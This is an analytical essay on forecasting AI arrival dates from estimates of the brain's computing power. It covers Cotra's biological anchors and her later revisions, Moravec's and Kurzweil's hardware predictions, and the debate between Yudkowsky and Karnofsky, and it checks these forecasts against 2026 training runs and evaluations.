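The genome anchor treats evolution as a search through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they produce. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so Cotra assumed a network with about that many parameters. She doubted that researchers could soon design such a network, since each parameter would have to be used in over a million times as much computation as usual. She found it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how much of an ordinary network's training must have a long horizon.

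For the evolution anchor, Cotra adds up the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumes the average one did about as much computation as a nematode worm.

Cotra called the long-horizon anchor a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that the amount of compute it implied, or less, would be enough. She gave the most weight to medium horizons because she expected shortcuts to shorten the horizon from months to hours or days, but not necessarily to seconds.

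### Substituting the emulation figures

Replacing 1e15 FLOP/s with the emulation roadmap's figures shows how much each anchor depends on the brain estimate. At the spiking level, 1e18 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds gives 1e27 FLOP for a lifetime. At the electrophysiology level, 1e22 FLOP/s gives 1e31 FLOP. The table applies the same change to Cotra's medians. Its lifetime row leaves out her adjustment for compute that was already affordable.

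| Anchor | Brain at 1e15 FLOP/s | Brain at 1e18 | Brain at 1e22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, including the factor of 1,000 | 1e27 | 1e30 | 1e34 |
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 3e36 | 4e43 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3e36 | 3e40 |
| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 8e39 | 1e47 |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 3e43 | 4e50 |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 1e41 | 1e41 |

A higher brain figure raises the neural-network anchors most because it implies a larger model, which takes more computation to run and needs more training examples. With α at 0.8, a tenfold higher brain figure means about 63 times as much training compute for these anchors, but only ten times as much for the lifetime and genome anchors. The evolution anchor does not change because it is calculated from worms, although anyone who thinks a human synapse takes 1,000 times more computation would probably think the same of a worm's.

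Cotra's model estimates the computing power needed to do the brain's tasks, not to copy a brain, so the higher figures for emulation do not give better forecasts.

### From training compute to a date

According to a 2022 summary by the research group Epoch AI, the rest of Cotra's model assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country.

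At Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon anchor's 3e34 FLOP would have cost $3e17, thousands of times the world's yearly output. To bring that down to one per cent of US GDP, then about $200 billion, cheaper hardware and better algorithms must together deliver a 1.5-million-fold improvement, or between 20 and 21 doublings. At Cotra's rates this takes 23 to 28 years, so the training run becomes affordable between about 2043 and 2048.

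The model combined all the anchors and gave a 10% chance that the compute would be affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. Her aggressive settings gave a median of about 2040 and her conservative ones about 2090. These are dates by which somebody could pay for the training run, and the finished system might come later.

### Cotra's revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030, mainly because she decided that a less capable model would suffice. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also seemed easier to learn from short-horizon training, since so much of the work exists as code. She gave more weight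 to scaling up language models with a horizon of about one second, and found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten.

One change, however, raised her estimate of the compute required. New scaling results suggested that a network of a given size should train on more data than she had assumed. Some readers objected that a more efficient way to train can't make AI harder to build, since developers could still use the old method. Cotra's reasoning works only if the brain determines how large the model must be. If developers need a certain level of performance and can choose any model size, the same discovery should move the forecast earlier.

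She has since given even odds for 2031 or 2032, but for a substantially weaker milestone than transformative AI. Cotra, by then at the AI evaluator METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software-engineering forecasts from that January felt "much too conservative" a month later.

### The error in algorithmic progress

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that the original report's forecast was too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while the later estimate was about three times. She was fairly close on hardware prices and spending. Her model implied that effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of computation and the efficiency of algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox used Epoch AI's data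 to estimate the growth at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, measured how much compute image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network. That amount had halved every 16 months, or about 1.7-fold progress a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise a system nobody has built. Alexander points out that measured progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and that matching AlexNet had become easy.

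Repeating the medium-horizon calculation with threefold yearly progress brings the date forward to about 2030, if somebody spends $200 billion by then. Crox also got 2030 when he put Epoch AI's figures into a later model by Tom Davidson that builds on Cotra's. Both models state growth rates more precisely than they were known. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values where it needed ranges, and the blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that its conclusion depended on only one or two parameters.

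The choice of anchor mattered less. According to Alexander, keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. He also argues that events have ruled out the shortest horizon, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours without being transformative. This argument confuses the length of a task with the length of a training example. If a model learns mainly by predicting the next word and can then do hours of work, short-horizon training has carried over to longer tasks, as the short-horizon anchor requires.

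### Comparing the anchors with real training runs

Six years of training runs now allow a rough check of Cotra's forecast. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used under 1e26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would take about 3,200 years to perform 1e26 FLOP.

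Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so a comparison with newer models has to account for six years of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from 2026, collects estimates of roughly threefold to fourfold progress a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about sixfold a year. The conversions below are rough calculations from these rates and do not come from any of the sources.

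| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | 1e26 FLOP in 2020 terms | Compared with Cotra's medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, Cotra's assumption | 5 | 5e26 | A twentieth of the lifetime anchor |
| Threefold | 730 | 7e28 | 7 times the lifetime anchor |
| Fourfold | 4,100 | 4e29 | 40 times the lifetime anchor |
| Sixfold | 47,000 | 5e30 | 500 times the lifetime anchor, half the short-horizon anchor |

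Even the figure for sixfold progress is about 600 times below the genome anchor and 6,000 times below the medium-horizon anchor. The long-horizon and evolution anchors are at least millions of times above it. Training a model with 1e26 FLOP in 2026 therefore tests only the two lowest anchors. If the model is not transformative, that is evidence against the lifetime anchor, but not decisive evidence, because Cotra gave that anchor a long tail of higher values. The evidence is much weaker if progress was threefold rather than sixfold.

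The conversion assumes that one rate held throughout the six years, that progress on benchmarks carries over to transformative work, and that an algorithmic improvement helps equally at every scale. A University of Chicago team found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Nobody has run 2020 algorithms anywhere near 5e30 FLOP, so nobody knows whether they would match a current model. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to backslashN that the most capable ones may have used more.

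In the same reply, Nesov also guesses that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters at a time. At two FLOP per parameter per token, and about four tokens per subjective second, such a model would use roughly 4e12 FLOP per subjective second, about 2,500 times less than the 1e16 in Cotra's neural-network anchors. Cotra had written that the lifetime anchor was most likely to hold if a model using only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per subjective second was large enough and could learn from examples a few seconds long. She thought a model that small was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to be much more efficient than the brain.

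## Whether brain-level computing power marks a threshold for AGI

Long before Cotra's forecast, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ray Kurzweil each estimated the brain's computing power and when computers would match it. People often summarise their view as the claim that brain-level computing power is a threshold, and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) follows once computers reach it. AGI means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks.

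That summary mixes three claims. The first is that brain-level computing power is necessary for AGI. The second is that it is sufficient, given the right software. The third is that the date it becomes available predicts when AGI will arrive. The third claim could be false even if the first two are true, because the right software might take another century to write.

### Moravec's estimate from the retina

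In the 1970s, Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls disagreeing because the laboratory's computer, at about a million operations per second, was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. His first rough estimate for the whole brain, written up in 1974, was 1e12 operations per second.

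He later based the estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood its job fairly well, and roboticists had written programs that did something similar. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasons that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so:

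1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 1e9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 1e14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gave the same figure for the retina but only 1e13 for the brain, and *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeated both. Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons, but later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Scaling the same retina figure by the neuron counts in the 1998 article, 1e8 in the retina and 1e11 in the brain, would give 1e12 for the brain, a hundredth of that article's volume-based estimate.

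Moravec estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work, not to emulate a brain. His figure allows 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec checked the brain estimate of 1e14 instructions a second against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would need about 16,000 instructions for each position, or 3e12 a second, to match it. That is a thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and if the brain estimate had been ten times higher or lower, a three-hundredth or a third might have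 seemed just as plausible.

The retina may also be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. A critic writing on Serendip Studio, an educational website, objected that brains seem built as much to generate novelty as to carry out particular computations, and did not know whether that raised or lowered the computing power required. The retina figure is itself uncertain, since the retina networks that Carlsmith reviewed imply a figure for the brain at least a hundred times Moravec's. Those networks copy the retina's signals, while Moravec estimated only the computation needed for edge and motion detection. Neither estimate shows how much of the retina's activity a thinking machine would need to reproduce.

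### Kurzweil's estimates

In his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil multiplied 1e11 neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2e16 calculations per second. This treats every connection as active 200 times a second, which is at least 200 times the average firing rates that Carlsmith later used.

In 2005 Kurzweil turned to parts of the brain whose work programmers had already imitated:

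- He scaled Moravec's retina figure by weight instead of volume, a factor of 75,000, and got about 1e14 calculations per second.
- Lloyd Watts estimated that locating sounds as well as people do takes 1e11. The brain regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of its neurons, so the whole brain comes to about 1e14.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, needed 1e8. The same rate for 1e11 neurons gives 1e15.

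Kurzweil treated the agreement between these results as support for the method, and used 1e16 to be cautious. But all three come from circuits for sensing or movement, the parts of the brain that programmers found easiest to imitate, so they are not direct evidence about planning or language.

He thought copying a particular person's knowledge and personality might take much more. He took the same 1e14 connections, each able to act every five milliseconds, and rounded the total to 1e16 events a second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per event to capture what happens inside a neuron's branches, which gave 1e19 calculations a second. The corrected figure for the roadmap's spiking network is also 1e19, although it is based on more connections, more frequent updates and far less computation per update.

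### The hardware dates

The table compares the two men's hardware forecasts with what happened. For home computers, it uses the V100 chip's 2020 price, at which $1,000 bought about 1e13 FLOP/s, and counts one FLOP as roughly one of the instructions or calculations in their forecasts.

| Forecast | Computing power | Machine | Expected date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 1e13 | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Reached by 2004, for about $6 million |
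| Moravec, 1988 | 1e13 | $1,000 computer | By 2030 | Reached in about 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | $1,000 computer | Before 2030 | Due by about 2028 if prices halve every 2.5 years |
| Kurzweil, early 1990s | 2e16 | Personal "neural computer" | 2012 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2001 | 2e16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020, then 2023 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e16 | Supercomputer | Early 2010s | Reached in 2011, by Japan's K computer |
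| Kurzweil, 2005 | 1e16 | $1,000 computer | About 2020 | Missed by a factor of about 1,000 |

The 2012 date comes from Kurzweil's *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*. Kurzweil and Moravec both forecast supercomputers well, and Moravec was slightly too cautious. Kurzweil's forecasts for cheap machines were much too early, partly because he expected specialised chips and idle computers on the internet to bring the date forward.

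Kurzweil also argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly mattered. He calculated that if his figure were a thousand times too low, the crossing point would come only about eight years later. That assumes computing gets cheaper at an ever faster rate. If prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, a factor of 1,000 takes 25 years. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects published estimates for the brain that run from 1e12 to 1e28, and at Cotra's rate prices would take about 130 years to fall by that factor. A forecaster who relies on the crossing point therefore has to justify a fairly precise brain estimate.

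### When they expected AI itself

*Biological Anchors* (2022), an essay by Scott Alexander, says that Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI by 2010. The 2021 essay that Alexander was reviewing, by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same claim. This seems to be a misreading, because the passage in Moravec's 1988 book says that a $10 million supercomputer would have enough power for a humanlike machine before 2010, not that anyone would have built such a machine by then.

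Moravec and Kurzweil both expected AGI well after 2010, so its absence that year does not refute their forecasts. In 1991 Moravec expected robots with most human abilities between 2030 and 2040, and robots that could replace people in every essential task after 2050. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use one of the first adequate supercomputers, a $20 million machine, to do the work of one person when millions of people were available. AI would have to wait for hardware that cost about $1,000. Kurzweil expected the software around 2030, about a decade after cheap hardware. His better-known date of 2045 is for the "Singularity", by which he meant a far larger expansion of intelligence.

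### Where the software would come from

Both men knew that hardware was not enough. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 description of hardware capacity as "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the rest to come from studying the brain. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* reports his prediction that better brain scans would produce effective models within two decades. He was wrong about how AI would develop, since the leading systems of 2026 came from training large networks on data, and neuroscientists still have no convincing emulation of a worm.

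Moravec expected machines to learn, and he separated training from use more than twenty years before Cotra. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, which would work through large training sets and copy the results into every robot. He didn't say how long training would take, but a factory computer running at 1e17 operations per second for a year would perform about 3e24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the 1e26 FLOP that Kaplan gives as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

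He also argued that software would follow hardware. From 1960 to 1990, the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second because falling prices led to more machines rather than faster ones, and progress was slow. After 1990 the computers' power doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive long distances. Programs for reading printed text followed the same pattern. At 10 million instructions per second they relied on hand-made rules for letter shapes, and above 100 million they could learn new typefaces from examples.

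This is suggestive, but the number of researchers and the amount of data were growing too. In a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, funders could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else.

Carl Shulman, a researcher quoted in *Biological Anchors*, defends a more careful version of this view. He argues that computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the AI workforce by only a few, so hardware probably explains more of the progress, including new methods that researchers could try only once they had fast enough machines. Chess provides some support for this. Paul Christiano calculated that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about a fiftieth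 of the winner's computing power, while modern hardware would have made the winner's computation more than 1,000 times cheaper. But he added that the old programs can't reach the 2015 standard of play on any amount of hardware. The fiftyfold reduction also shows that the computing power needed for a given ability is not fixed.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Yudkowsky's essay argues against using brain estimates at all to predict when AGI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these. Brain estimates are for the computing power that evolution's design uses, and engineers will probably build something quite different.

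He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and he thinks the same is true of computation.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take watts seriously as a basis for forecasting AI if they were related to AI progress as computation is. AI improves fairly steadily as it gets more computation, and it began to succeed at vision and speech as its computing power came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. This answers the analogy well and justifies forecasting AI from trends in computing power, but it gives less reason to think that 1e15 FLOP/s is a threshold for AGI.

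Yudkowsky also denies that brain-level computing power is necessary. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain must do an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can imitate a parallel machine by doing the steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast chip, because some steps need the result of the previous one. A design that exploits the chip's speed at sequential steps could need fewer operations than the brain. The argument is sound, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many fewer.

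Vanessa Kosoy suggested that the brain's computing power could still be an upper limit on what AGI requires. If researchers soon find nearly the best algorithm for whatever computing power they have, they should match the brain by the time they have its computing power, and sooner if evolution's algorithm is a poor one. Charlie Steiner objected that better software might change the hardware requirement by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves. The record is against Kosoy's argument if it refers to run-time compute, because Roadrunner passed 1e15 FLOP/s in 2008 and AGI had not followed 18 years later. The argument might still hold for training compute.

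In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky uses Cotra's model to judge which arrival dates for transformative AI would be surprising, a more modest use than its critics assume. He concedes that the model treats computing power as the only major obstacle, and that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training it describes. But he expected even enormous training runs to be affordable by 2060, when researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems, so he put the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%. He put it at two in three by 2100 and at least 10% by 2036.

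The argument works better against very late dates than against early ones. Plentiful computing power makes a long delay harder to explain, but scarce computing power rules out an early arrival only if the forecaster knows how much AGI needs, and Yudkowsky says nobody does. Karnofsky found it hard to see how anyone could put more than 50% on arrival by 2036. That limit now looks too low, since updating the estimate of algorithmic progress in a model like Cotra's moves its central date to about 2030.

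Yudkowsky's own expectations have a mixed record. He expected a new approach to overtake the methods Cotra extrapolated. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this had not happened by 2026, but credits him with expecting AI sooner than 2050.

### What current models use and what they can do

The run-time compute of a language model is easy to approximate:

run-time compute (FLOP/s) = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

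A token is a word or part of a word, and the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The formula leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

DeepSeek's open-weight model V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. At 50 tokens a second, much faster than anyone speaks, one copy uses 3.7e12 FLOP/s, about 270 times less than Carlsmith's brain estimate of 1e15. V3 is no longer among the strongest models, and the leading American companies don't publish their models' sizes. Nesov's guess for the size of Claude Opus 4 gives 4.5e13 FLOP/s at the same speed, still about 22 times less than Carlsmith's estimate.

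METR reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the limit was about one hour. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s does about 1e20 FLOP in 27 hours. A model of the size Nesov guessed could process 100 million tokens with the same amount of computation, although a large team of agents might use more than that.

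AI models still fall short of people in some ways. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop at their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying which findings mattered. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

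These models make it harder to argue that any particular kind of work, such as programming, requires brain-level computing power. AGI might still require it, because none of these models is an AGI and the abilities they lack might be the ones that need more computation. The comparison also depends on the brain estimate. At 1e13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, a model of the size Nesov guessed would already use more computing power than the brain.

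There is clearer evidence that brain-level hardware alone is not enough for AGI. Companies run AI on clusters with far more than 1e15 FLOP/s, and the models still can't do Epoch AI's work to its standard. This doesn't test Carlsmith's estimate, which assumes the right software, because nobody knows how close current software is to the best possible.

If AGI arrives around 2030, as it still could, that would be only weak support for a threshold, even though it would be close to when Kurzweil expected the software and Moravec expected cheap brain-level hardware. Both men tied their dates to machines costing about $1,000, but AI companies spent billions of dollars on large clusters instead of waiting for such machines. And between March 2025 and November 2026, while METR's measure rose from one hour to as many as 27 hours, the price of computation would have fallen by less than half at Cotra's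 rate.
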